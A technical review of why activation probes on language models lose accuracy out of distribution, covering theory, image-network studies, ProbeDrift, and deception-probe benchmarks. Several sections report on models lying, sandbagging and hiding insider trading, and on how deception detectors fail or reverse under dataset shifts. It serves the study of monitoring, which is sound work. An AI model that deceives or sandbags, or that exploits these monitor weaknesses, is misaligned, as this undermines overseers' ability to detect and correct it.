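ID accuracy also can't show which side of the peak the probe is on. Training moves the probe towards 45° from either side. A run that goes from 25° to 45° gains 0.2 points of ID accuracy while its OOD accuracy falls from 83% to 50%. A run that goes from 65° to 45° has the same ID curve, but its OOD accuracy rises from 17% to 50%.

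In these swings the ranking of the statements also changes, unlike in the swings that occur when many scores lie close to the decision threshold. AUROC on the negated statements is 0.76 at 35°, 0.50 at 45° and 0.24 at 55°. A probe beyond 45° ranks negated statements backwards, which is one possible explanation for the reversed rankings that Poulis and colleagues found at some layers.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and most of a probe's rotation may be in directions that don't affect accuracy on either test set. The angle between two versions of a probe is therefore a poor predictor of how much its OOD accuracy will change.

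### Shifts that leave both accuracies flat

Suppose the new data have the same noise but class means at ν and −ν. If α is the angle between the probe direction and ν, accuracy on the new data is Φ(‖ν‖ cos α). As a function of α, this accuracy is flat at zero and steepest at 90°. Near the end of training, the effect of a small change in probe direction on OOD accuracy therefore depends on the angle between the best directions for the training data and the new data.

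The next table shows the same probe under two milder shifts. In one, the match feature no longer varies with the label. In the other, both features keep their signs, but their class means are ±1 instead of ±2.

| Angle θ | Match feature uninformative | Both features half as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 25° | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| 35° | 94.9% | 91.8% |
| 45° | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 55° | 87.4% | 91.8% |

When both features weaken equally, the best direction is still 45°, and OOD accuracy is lower than ID accuracy but nearly as flat. When the match feature becomes uninformative, the best direction is 0°, and OOD accuracy falls by 9 points between 25° and 55°.

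The problem would also disappear if the match feature did not predict the label in either dataset. Both accuracies would then equal Φ(2 cos θ), which peaks at 0°, and training would move the probe towards that angle.

However, a feature can lower OOD accuracy even if it is uncorrelated with the label in training. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) trained a ResNet on coloured pictures of cats and dogs. Colour was unrelated to the label, yet OOD accuracy was lower by about 20% or more. The paper also added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, whatever its class. Making the line brighter in testing reduced accuracy by at least 27%.

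A probe can fail in the same way if it gives an irrelevant feature a little weight and that feature shifts a lot in the new data. Suppose the match feature is pure noise in training and the probe is at 10°, so its ID accuracy is 97.6%. If the match feature is 10 higher in every new statement, all the scores rise by 1.7. Nearly all the true statements stay on the correct side of the threshold, but about 41% of the false ones cross it, and accuracy falls to 80%.

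### Accuracy curves from image networks

Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, measured how closely ID and OOD accuracy follow each other within a training run. One of their datasets, TerraIncognita, has 24,788 wildlife photographs from four locations, in ten classes. They fine-tuned all of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on photographs from three locations and tested it on the fourth.

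Arpit and colleagues did six training runs of 5,000 steps for each test location. The runs differed in their seeds, in settings such as weight decay, and in which fifth of the photographs from the three training locations served as the validation set. Every 300 steps, they recorded accuracy on the validation set and on the test location. They also kept a running average of the network's weights from step 100 onwards and tested the averaged network at the same points.

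The paper plots the accuracy curves of several runs for location L38. Validation accuracy was fairly steady, but accuracy on the new location swung up and down throughout training. With averaged weights, both curves were much smoother.

Arpit and colleagues ranked the checkpoints of each run by validation accuracy and by accuracy on the new location, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if they are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the mean and standard error over runs.

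| Test location | Single checkpoints | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| L100 | 0.21 ± 0.07 | 0.90 ± 0.05 |
| L38 | 0.12 ± 0.13 | 0.83 ± 0.05 |
| L43 | 0.30 ± 0.06 | 0.67 ± 0.18 |
| L46 | 0.03 ± 0.11 | 0.52 ± 0.14 |

For L38 and L46, the correlation between single checkpoints is within one standard error of zero. Choosing the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy was little better for accuracy on the new location than choosing one at random.

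Averaging removes most of the jitter and leaves the slow trends, and any two curves that rise steadily have a rank correlation near 1. The high correlations in the last column therefore suggest that both accuracies tended to improve over a run, and that jitter hid this in the single checkpoints. They don't show that every small change in the averaged validation accuracy is informative.

Arpit and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other datasets. Averaging raised the correlation for 19 of the 22 test domains (locations or styles of image). On the largest dataset, DomainNet, the correlation was already between 0.65 and 0.96 without averaging. The researchers had tripled the number of training steps on DomainNet because the training loss was high, so both accuracies were probably still rising for much of the run. The clearest exception was the photographs in PACS, a dataset that also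 contains paintings, cartoons and sketches. Averaging changed the correlation there from 0.09 to −0.38, so later averaged checkpoints tended to do better on validation data and worse on photographs. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and further training on the other styles may have overwritten some of what it had learned that was useful for photographs.

Averaging also didn't make validation accuracy a reliable way to choose between runs. With or without averaging, the correlation between validation and test accuracy across runs was inconsistent on PACS and TerraIncognita.

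These experiments trained whole image networks, so it is an inference that their results apply to probes. Training changed the networks' features, whereas training a linear probe on a frozen network only moves a flat boundary through fixed features. The two-feature example shows that moving the boundary is enough to produce the same pattern, but not how often this happens with real activations. A researcher could test this with little compute by saving a probe after every epoch and computing the same rank correlation.

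### Bias and variance on new data

Arpit and colleagues explain the benefit of averaging by splitting a single network's expected loss on new data into the sum of a bias and a variance. The bias is the loss of a combined predictor that averages the outputs of all the networks that training might have produced. The variance is the average distance between one network's predictions and the combined predictions. Combining networks therefore removes the variance and leaves the bias.

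Suppose two checkpoints of a probe give a true statement scores of +2 and −2. Their logistic losses are 0.127 and 2.127, which average 1.127. The average score is 0, and its loss, 0.693, is the bias. The remaining 0.434 of the average loss is the variance.

Arpit and colleagues averaged weights instead of outputs, which gives a different result in a deep network. To compare the two, they expanded the network's output around the averaged weights. The first-order terms cancel, and the second-order terms they measured on TerraIncognita were close to zero compared with the outputs. For a linear probe, averaging the weights averages the scores exactly, because each score is a weighted sum.

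This account explains why averaging lowers the loss, but the same split applies to in-distribution data, so it doesn't explain why predictions vary more on new data. The two-feature example offers a reason. Turning the probe in some directions raises the training loss a lot, while turning it in others barely raises it. Variation builds up in the directions that barely affect the training loss, and predictions on new data can be sensitive to those directions.

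Averaging checkpoints doesn't correct an error they all share. If checkpoints fluctuate between 35° and 55°, their average is close to 45°, and its accuracy on negated statements is only about 50%. Arpit and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can't reduce the bias.

### Earlier evidence from different seeds

Researchers had already noticed a similar pattern across runs with different seeds. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

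All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out pairs from MNLI. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a test set designed to detect networks that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This fails when the subject and object change places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs. Accuracy was fairly consistent across runs in five of the six main HANS categories.

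The BERT runs may have differed by more than a small rotation of one classifier. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work by Juneja and colleagues found that runs that did well on these word-overlap pairs lie in separate basins from runs that failed. Basins are low-loss regions with higher loss between them. MLP and attention probes could also have separate basins, but a linear probe can't because its loss is convex.

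In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different predictors with about the same accuracy on held-out data from the training source. If those predictors behave differently on other data, ID accuracy can't determine which one the procedure will return.

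D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the most accurate predictor on the training source has to use a spurious feature. Repeated runs should all fail in the same way under a structural conflict, whereas underspecification makes them fail by different amounts. The two-feature example contains both problems. There is a structural conflict because the match feature raises ID accuracy from 97.7% to 99.8%, so the best probe for plain statements must use it, and that probe scores 50% on negated statements. The spread in OOD accuracy from 69% at 35° to 31% at 55° is due to underspecification, since the two probes have the same ID accuracy.

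D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, each from a different seed. They tested the networks on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, and on artificially degraded copies of the ImageNet test images. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of their accuracy.

| Test images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 |
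| Reduced contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 |

The spread on pixelated images was more than 20 times the spread on standard ones, but on ObjectNet it was only about twice as large, so the seed's effect depends on the shift. Accuracy on the standard images also poorly predicted which networks did better on the degraded ones. Likewise, for Jordan's ImageNet networks, accuracy on the standard test set explained less than 1% of the variation on any of the three shifted sets. Jordan links the larger spread on such data to a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who found in logistic regression that predictions can depend more on the initial weights when test data fall outside the range of the training data. The part of a probe's weights that training leaves unchanged would have this effect.

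Two of the examples in the paper by D'Amour and colleagues are closer to linear probes. One used linear models to predict the pressure inside people's eyes from their genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use one variant as a stand-in for the others in its cluster. The researchers built 1,000 models with different stand-ins. The models' performance was similar on British people, the group used for training, but varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. However, the models differed in their input features, not in their seeds or training steps.

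The other example is a theoretical analysis of a network with fixed random weights in its hidden layer and a trained linear output, which resembles a linear probe on an untrained network. When such networks are very large, two random draws of the hidden weights give practically the same ID error. Yet D'Amour and colleagues could choose a small shift in the inputs that tripled one network's error and hardly affected the other's.

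### Why ID and OOD accuracy often rise together across models

There is also a lot of evidence that better ID accuracy comes with better OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to large image networks. They plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy on a probit scale, which applies the inverse of Φ to each accuracy and so stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For several pairs of datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. R² was 0.997 across 1,060 models between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, a newer dataset built to resemble it, and 0.984 between satellite images from different years and regions. Linear probes on CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, deviated less from the line than CLIP did without further training.

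A trend like this can exist across models even if it breaks down within a run. In the two-feature example, a probe at 25° on a good layer has 99.6% ID accuracy and 83% OOD accuracy. On a layer with twice as much noise, a probe at the same angle has 90.8% ID accuracy and 69% OOD accuracy. A better layer improves both, and on a probit scale all probes at this angle lie on one straight line. Within a run, the layer and its noise stay the same. Late in training, only the angle changes, which moves OOD accuracy off the line.

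But Miller and colleagues also tested networks after every epoch and found that they stayed close to the line throughout training, with an R² of 0.99. This seems to contradict the weak correlations on TerraIncognita. The difference in datasets may explain much of the discrepancy, but the range of accuracies also differs. A whole run goes from a poor network to a good one, and R² is high when the range of accuracies is wide compared with the scatter around the line.

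For example, suppose OOD accuracy on the probit scale equals ID accuracy plus a random deviation with a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 0.9 points when accuracy is near 90%. If ID accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 on this scale, about two thirds of the models score between 78% and 96%, and

R² = 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.05²) = 0.99

Now take only the late checkpoints of one run, with ID accuracies that have a standard deviation of 0.02 on the same scale, or about 0.35 points. The deviations from the line are as large as before, but

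R² = 0.02² / (0.02² + 0.05²) = 0.14

The line can therefore predict OOD accuracy well over a whole run and still be nearly useless for choosing among the last ten checkpoints.

The line doesn't appear for every shift, either. Miller and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a hospital not in the training data. Networks with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on the new hospital's images. Averaging each type of model over ten runs didn't remove the variation.

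Their theory for linear classifiers suggests that a shift's effect on accuracy depends on its direction relative to the probe's. The theory assumes that the noise is equal in all directions and that the shift moves the class means in a random direction chosen independently of the classifier. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly close to a right angle with the probe's, so the shift barely changes the scores. With 5,120 dimensions and a shift of two noise standard deviations, the theorem implies that a probe with 90% ID accuracy will have an OOD accuracy between about 88.6% and 91.3% at least 95% of the time. This holds if the shift doesn't also shrink the original class means or change the noise.

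Negation doesn't meet these conditions because it reverses a feature that predicts the label in training, so the shift lies along a direction the probe has learned to use. It also matters that real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. When Miller and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 images equally in every direction, R² was only 0.44, but it was 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images.

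### When better ID accuracy goes with worse OOD accuracy

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the usual positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy can reverse. They trained more than 400 image networks on satellite photographs in which the region was a spurious clue to the label. Among networks that fitted every training label, higher ID accuracy went with higher OOD accuracy when the labels were correct, but with lower OOD accuracy when the researchers added label noise with a probability of 0.5. The correlation was weaker but still positive among networks that didn't fit all the noisy labels, whether because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or a smaller size.

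Sanyal and colleagues argue that a classifier can fit a wrong label only by using features irrelevant to the task. Each of these features may get a tiny weight, but their effects can add up. Suppose a probe gives 2,700 irrelevant directions a weight of 0.01 each, and new data shift each one by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score. Every score then falls by 2.7, so a true statement that would have scored 2 scores −0.7 and is misclassified as false. Sanyal and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear classifiers. In their simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because they contained more wrong labels to fit.

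The theorem requires the shift to go against the weights on average. If the 2,700 shifts in the example had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically change a score by only about 0.05. Sanyal and colleagues argue that the shift is unlikely to be at an exact right angle to the weights. But in many dimensions a random shift is nearly at a right angle to them, which is why Miller and colleagues obtain a straight line. The two theorems differ mainly in whether the shift is related to what the classifier has learned.

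The probe in the running example can also fit noisy labels. If the results of Sanyal and colleagues apply to this probe, ID accuracy would be least informative about OOD accuracy late in training, after the probe has fitted those labels.

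## How to read a drop in out-of-distribution accuracy

Suppose the city probe classifies 95% of its held-out statements correctly but only 60% of the statements in a new dataset. The cause could be the decision threshold, the probe direction, the activations or the labels. A researcher with labelled examples from the new dataset can tell most of these causes apart by computing the AUROC, refitting the probe and training one probe on both datasets. The table gives some typical results.

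| Old probe's AUROC on new data | Refitted probe's AUROC on new data | AUROC within each dataset of one probe trained on both | Likely cause of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Not needed | Not needed | The threshold no longer suits the scores |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | Not needed | A probe of this kind can't read the property from the new activations |
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.97 | The old probe read something that only correlated with the property |
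| 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.75 | The new activations encode the property differently, or the labels mean something else |

### When AUROC holds but accuracy falls

If accuracy drops on the new data but AUROC does not, the probe still ranks true statements above false ones as well as before, and the drop usually happens because the scores have shifted relative to the threshold. A new threshold fixes this, but choosing one normally requires labelled examples from the new source.

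Accuracy can also fall because the mix of labels has changed. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 95% of true statements and 75% of false ones. Its accuracy is 85% when the two are equally common and 79% when four fifths of the statements are false, although neither the scores nor the threshold has changed.

AUROC can fall even when the only problem is the threshold. Suppose half of the new statements are plain sentences, which score +1 if true and −1 if false, and the other half are questions with answers, which score 5 points higher (+6 if true and +4 if false). AUROC over the whole dataset is only 0.75, because every true plain sentence (+1) scores below every false answer (+4). Computing AUROC separately for each format gives 1, which shows that the probe still ranks statements correctly within each format.

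### Refitting the probe

A refitted probe has the same design as the original probe but is trained on part of the new dataset. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, compared original and refitted probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a linear probe on role-played deception and tested it on two datasets about hiding insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging. Refitted probes scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations contained usable information that the original probe had missed.

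However, a refitted probe can also rely on a new shortcut. In 2026, another researcher tested linear probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three deception datasets released by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Probes trained and tested on the sandbagging answers scored 0.99 to 1.00 on every model. Such high scores on even the smallest model suggest that some detail of the answers revealed the label. Results from refitted probes therefore need the same control tasks and text-only baselines as other in-distribution results.

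If the refitted probe also fails, the information may still be in the activations. The new dataset may be too small, the layer or token may be a poor choice, or reading the property may require a nonlinear probe.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used refitting to study how changes in wording affect the activations. They added typos and punctuation to true and false statements, negated them, changed their word order, and machine-translated them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each changed version. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, AUROC was at least 0.96 on a dataset of simple statements before any changes. It fell as typos, punctuation and unusual word order made the text less probable under the language model. Translation also lowered AUROC, even though it left the text about as probable as before.

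Earlier researchers had found that MLP probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones. Negation barely affected the refitted MLP probe, so Haller and colleagues attributed the earlier failure to the trained probe rather than to the activations.

They concluded from the other results that language models' representations of truth depend on superficial features of the text. But a typo can also make it unclear which city a statement is about, and a mistranslated statement may no longer match its label. The refitted probe's score would fall in either case, so we can't tell these causes apart by refitting alone.

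### Training one probe on both datasets

If a single probe does well on both datasets, some direction works for both, but training the old probe on its data didn't find that direction. The datasets should contain the same proportion of true statements, because otherwise the probe can gain accuracy just by detecting which dataset a statement comes from.

Ying and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with many datasets. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as definitions, facts or logic, transferred well to the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lies. In sycophantic lies, the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. In "expectation-inverted" lies, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against the user's expectation and counts as the lie. A probe trained on all the datasets together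 did well on every one. Ying and colleagues concluded that the activations contain general truth directions that the narrower probes had missed.

A probe trained on both datasets can also succeed without any shared truth feature. Suppose true and false statements have the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in one dataset, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the other. A probe trained on either dataset alone can be useless on the other, but a probe with weights (1, 1) classifies both perfectly by adding two separate detectors. This is easy to do when activations have thousands of dimensions. Testing the probe on a third dataset, left out of training, can help show whether it learned a general truth direction, which should work there too, or a sum of narrow ones, which probably won't.

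Yoo and Skapars avoided this problem by training only on the original data. They took the top 100 principal components of the role-playing activations (the directions in which the activations varied most) and searched for a small subset on which a probe trained on role-playing would transfer. With 14 or 15 components on average, AUROC rose by 0.22 on the harder insider-trading dataset and by 0.23 on sandbagging. The role-playing data were therefore enough to learn weights that transfer, once the search had removed the directions that impaired transfer.

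The search chose the components using labels from the new datasets, so it shows what is possible but isn't a usable method. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model choose 19 components that it judged to reflect a general contrast, without seeing the new data. This raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

When both refitted probes succeed but the joint probe fails, the datasets may encode the property in conflicting ways. For example, if the only informative number is +1 for true statements in one dataset and −1 for true statements in the other, no linear probe can classify both. An MLP probe might still succeed if the activations also encode which dataset a statement comes from. Too little data or too much weight decay can also make a joint probe fail.

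Researchers sometimes compare probe directions instead. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most pairs of truth probes trained on different tasks had a cosine below 0.5, and concluded that language models represent truth differently in each task. That evidence is fairly weak, since probes at a wide angle can still classify nearly all statements alike, as described earlier. Ying and colleagues used the Mahalanobis cosine instead, which gives little weight to directions in which activations hardly vary. For weight vectors a and b, it is

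cos(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the refitted probe separates the labels almost perfectly, its scores will correlate strongly with those of any other probe that does too, which makes the 98% less surprising. The measure also can't predict transfer to an unlabelled dataset, because it requires a probe trained on that dataset.

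### When the labels mean different things

All these tests require a label to mean the same thing in both datasets. Suppose a probe makes no mistakes by the training definition, but the new dataset's definition reverses a random quarter of the labels in each class. The probe then scores 75% accuracy and 0.75 AUROC on the new dataset, even though it still makes no mistakes by the training definition.

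A probe's accuracy can drop on a new dataset because that dataset defines the label differently, and deception datasets are especially prone to this problem. The dataset in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) counts an answer as deceptive if the system prompt told the model to deceive, but in 29–41% of those examples the model gave the correct answer anyway. For the smaller of the two models tested this way, the probe's AUROC was 0.998 on examples in which the model had lied and 0.999 on those in which it hadn't, so the probe was evidently detecting the situation set up by the prompt. It could fail on a dataset that counts only actual lies as deceptive, even if the model represents lying the same way in both datasets.

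The grading method can matter just as much. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* trained a probe to predict GPT-5's grades for long answers to biomedical questions. The probe's prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), where 0 is chance, was 0.69 on new answers graded by GPT-5. On the same dataset, the PRR was −0.08 when the grades came from AlignScore, which measures how well an answer agrees with a reference answer.

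To check whether the datasets were labelled differently, a researcher can relabel a random sample from each by a single written definition and test the old probe again. This works well for facts about cities but less well for lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, had GPT-5 review their labels, and about a quarter of the labels changed. They point out that a model playing a company's spokesperson may say false things without representing them as lies. People would have to agree on what counts as lying before relabelling could settle such a case.

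### Scores below chance

An AUROC of 0.2 means that a true statement scores lower than a false one in 80% of pairs, so reversing the sign of every score would give an AUROC of 0.8. The probe detects an informative feature, but that feature's relation to the label has reversed. The match feature in the two-feature example has this effect on negated statements.

Poulis and colleagues found an extreme drop with probes trained on plain factual statements. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on held-out plain statements. On the negated versions, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but probes in the middle layers transferred well.

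In the test on five open models, deception probes trained on role-playing data usually scored honest answers above deceptive ones on sandbagging data, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The standard errors were at most 0.016, so sampling error can't explain the reversal. The role-playing data consist of free-form dialogues, while the sandbagging data consist of multiple-choice answers. The probes may therefore have picked up a feature of style or format that goes with deception in one dataset and honesty in the other, but the test didn't identify it.

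The choice of layer may matter too. The AUROC of 0.157 came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at a layer about a quarter of the way through the network. Yoo and Skapars got 0.606 with the same model and pair of datasets, but at layer 15 of 32. Both tests used logistic regression on activations averaged over the model's response. The difference in layer probably explains the gap, but the tests also differed in some other details.

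A probe can also rank examples in reverse when the training and test labels have opposite meanings. Ying and colleagues trained a probe for expectation-inverted lies on data that labelled true statements as lies. It scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, roughly as expected if it tracked factual truth. When a probe scores below chance on held-out data from the training source, the cause may instead be a split that left the training and test sets dependent, as in the earlier example of statements about India.

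A small labeled sample is enough to detect a reversal. With ten examples of each label, an AUROC of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.1, so it is clearly below 0.5. But a researcher can't flip the sign of every probe applied to a new dataset, because the original sign may be right on the next one. A flipped probe also still relies on the same unreliable feature.

Averaging over datasets can hide reversals. In the test on five models, each model had six combinations of training and test dataset, and the mean AUROC over all 30 results was 0.468. Eleven results were below 0.5, including the five strong reversals from role-playing to sandbagging. Without those five, the mean was 0.52. From the overall mean alone, the probes appear to have learned nothing transferable. A probe with an AUROC of 0.8 on one dataset and 0.2 on another has the same mean as one with 0.5 on both, so researchers should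 report each result.

### ProbeDrift

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* introduced ProbeDrift, a set of tests that varies the training data but keeps the amount fixed. The paper covers over 2,000 probes trained to predict how reliable a language model's answers are, nearly all of them on 1,800 examples.

PRR measures how much the answers improve when a researcher discards the ones the probe rates least reliable. The first step is to discard answers one at a time, starting with the least reliable, and record the average correctness of those that remain. Suppose there are two right and two wrong answers, and the probe discards them in the order wrong, right, wrong, right. The average correctness of the remaining answers is 0.5 at the start, then 0.667, 0.5 and 1, so the mean over the whole process is 0.667. The best possible order discards both wrong answers first and has a mean of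 0.792, while a random order averages 0.5. PRR is the probe's gain over random order divided by the largest possible gain:

PRR = (0.667 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.57

The probe's AUROC on these four answers is 0.75. Unlike AUROC, PRR can use partial grades, such as 0.6 for a partly correct answer.

ProbeDrift compares five sources of training data for each test dataset. For a test on SciQ, a set of science questions, they are:

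- SciQ's own training questions
- 200 examples from each of nine other datasets, covering both question answering and summarisation
- one other question-answering dataset, about medicine
- three summarisation datasets
- one summarisation dataset

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three test datasets with short answers and three with long ones. The baseline is the probability the language model assigned to its own answer. It involves no training, so it is the same in every column.

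| Method | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers: MLP probe, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Short answers: MLP probe, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Short answers: baseline | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Long answers: MLP probe, middle layer | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
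| Long answers: baseline | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the middle-layer probe beats the baseline only when its training and test data come from the same dataset. Only one supervised method in the comparison beat the baseline on Llama after a shift. It combines a probe with the baseline, and it scored 0.59 when trained on nine other datasets. On Gemma-2-9B, the middle-layer probe never beat the baseline's score of 0.64. The probe scored 0.58 on the same dataset and between 0.11 and 0.35 after a shift.

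The scores don't fall steadily across the five settings, which the paper presents as increasingly far from the test data. The middle-layer probe scored lower after training on a single dataset from the same task (0.26) than after training on several from a different task (0.35). According to the paper, the settings also differ in the variety of their data and the length of the answers. They are better treated as separate shifts than as points on one scale.

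Some of the drop also comes from the grading. When GPT-5 graded the short test answers, the same probe scored 0.68, 0.55, 0.31, 0.48 and 0.45. On the biomedical questions with long answers, a probe trained and tested on GPT-5's grades scored 0.69 when trained on the same dataset and 0.46 when trained on a different task. So the near-zero scores for long answers don't show that probes can't transfer to them.

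Refitted linear probes could still do fairly well on each dataset, so the paper concludes that the information remains in the activations but its relation to correctness changes.

#### Layers and tokens

The next table gives average scores for the MLP probe at different layers of six language models.

| Layer | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
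| 12 before the middle | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 4 before the middle | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 8 after the middle | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Last | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On the same dataset, scores differ by at most 0.04 between layers, from four layers before the middle through to the last. On a different task, the score falls from 0.20 at the middle layer to 0.05 at the last. Very early layers do badly in every column. The best layer also varies between models, and for Qwen-2.5-3B it was eight layers after the middle.

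The choice of token showed a similar pattern. When the probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, averaging activations over the whole answer scored 0.59, and using the last token alone scored 0.57. When the probe was trained on a different task, the scores were 0.20 and 0.08. A researcher who chose the layer and token using validation data from the training source would have little reason to prefer the choices that transferred better.

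#### Seeds and architectures

The main results come from one seed per probe, which makes some individual scores unreliable. A last-layer probe trained on summarisation scored −0.33 on SciQ with the main seed, but averaged −0.02 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The negative scores in the first table may therefore be partly due to chance. The overall decline is more reliable because it also appears in averages over five seeds and three datasets. For the middle-layer probe, these fell from 0.58 on the same dataset to 0.31 with nine other datasets and 0.22 with a different task.

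Changing the probe's architecture made much less difference than changing which layer was probed. MLP probes with two to five layers scored between 0.57 and 0.60 when trained and tested on the same dataset, and between 0.21 and 0.25 when trained on a different task. The linear probe trained by gradient descent transferred about as well, but linear probes computed with an exact formula did worse.

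The paper also tested a method that uses the probe near its training data and switches to the baseline further away. Once an activation is further from the training data than half of the training examples are, the method uses only the baseline. It scored 0.61 on short answers after training on nine other datasets, but 0.57 under the other three shifts, the same as the baseline.

### Why studies of transfer disagree

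Some studies report much better transfer than ProbeDrift does. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 survey, trained about 1,500 linear probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight training methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. It measured "recovered accuracy", a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. In the middle and later layers, 36% of probes had a recovered accuracy above 80%, and the best probe averaged 92.8%.

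Recovered accuracy makes transfer look better than it is because it doesn't count chance as zero. If the best refitted probe is 95% accurate, a probe needs only 76% accuracy to recover 80%. If the best refitted probe is only 62.5% accurate, guessing at random, with 50% accuracy, also recovers 80%. A commenter raised a similar objection, and the survey's author replied that the refitted accuracies had seemed sensible but didn't publish the full list.

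The survey also avoided the problem of a shifted threshold. For most datasets, it counted a probe as correct if the probe scored the true answer higher than a false answer to the same question. For the rest, it used the threshold that worked best on the new data.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied a harder kind of transfer in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They tested whether a probe could reveal what a model knows when its output is wrong. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

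The scale ran from an average AUROC of 0.53, for probes trained on Bob's wrong answers, to 0.87, for probes trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 75% of that gap, for an AUROC of about 0.79. When the questions didn't also get harder, it recovered 89%. Logistic regression refitted on Bob's prompts with the correct labels recovered 98%, so the models still represented the right answers almost as clearly when giving wrong ones.

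Detectors do worse when the type of lie changes. In the test on five open models, mean AUROC was 0.88–0.91 on held-out data from the training dataset and 0.468 on the other datasets. Hopkins and colleagues found a smaller drop after fine-tuning Gemma-3 language models to answer whether they had lied, though this isn't direct evidence about probes on frozen activations. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but AUROC reached only 0.70–0.75 on other types. More epochs didn't close the gap, and most of the improvement came within the first 50 steps.

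Differences in the shifts explain a good deal of this disagreement. *Rift* (2026) tested the mildest shift, training probes on lies about one subject and testing them on two others. The AUROC was 1.000 for all six combinations, but every subject used the same prompt template, and the paper notes that the probe may have learned the template. Mallen and colleagues also kept the template, changing only the name and the difficulty. The survey covered a wider range of data, but its datasets came from three earlier papers and the transfer results clustered by paper, which suggests that prompt format mattered. The test on five models changed the subject, the format and the type of deception at once.

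Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did. A detector trained on models that denied being able to produce ASCII pictures also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly, but one trained on factual lies didn't work on role-playing.

No two papers reviewed for ProbeDrift used the same combination of out-of-distribution datasets, and 54% tested only one kind of distribution shift.

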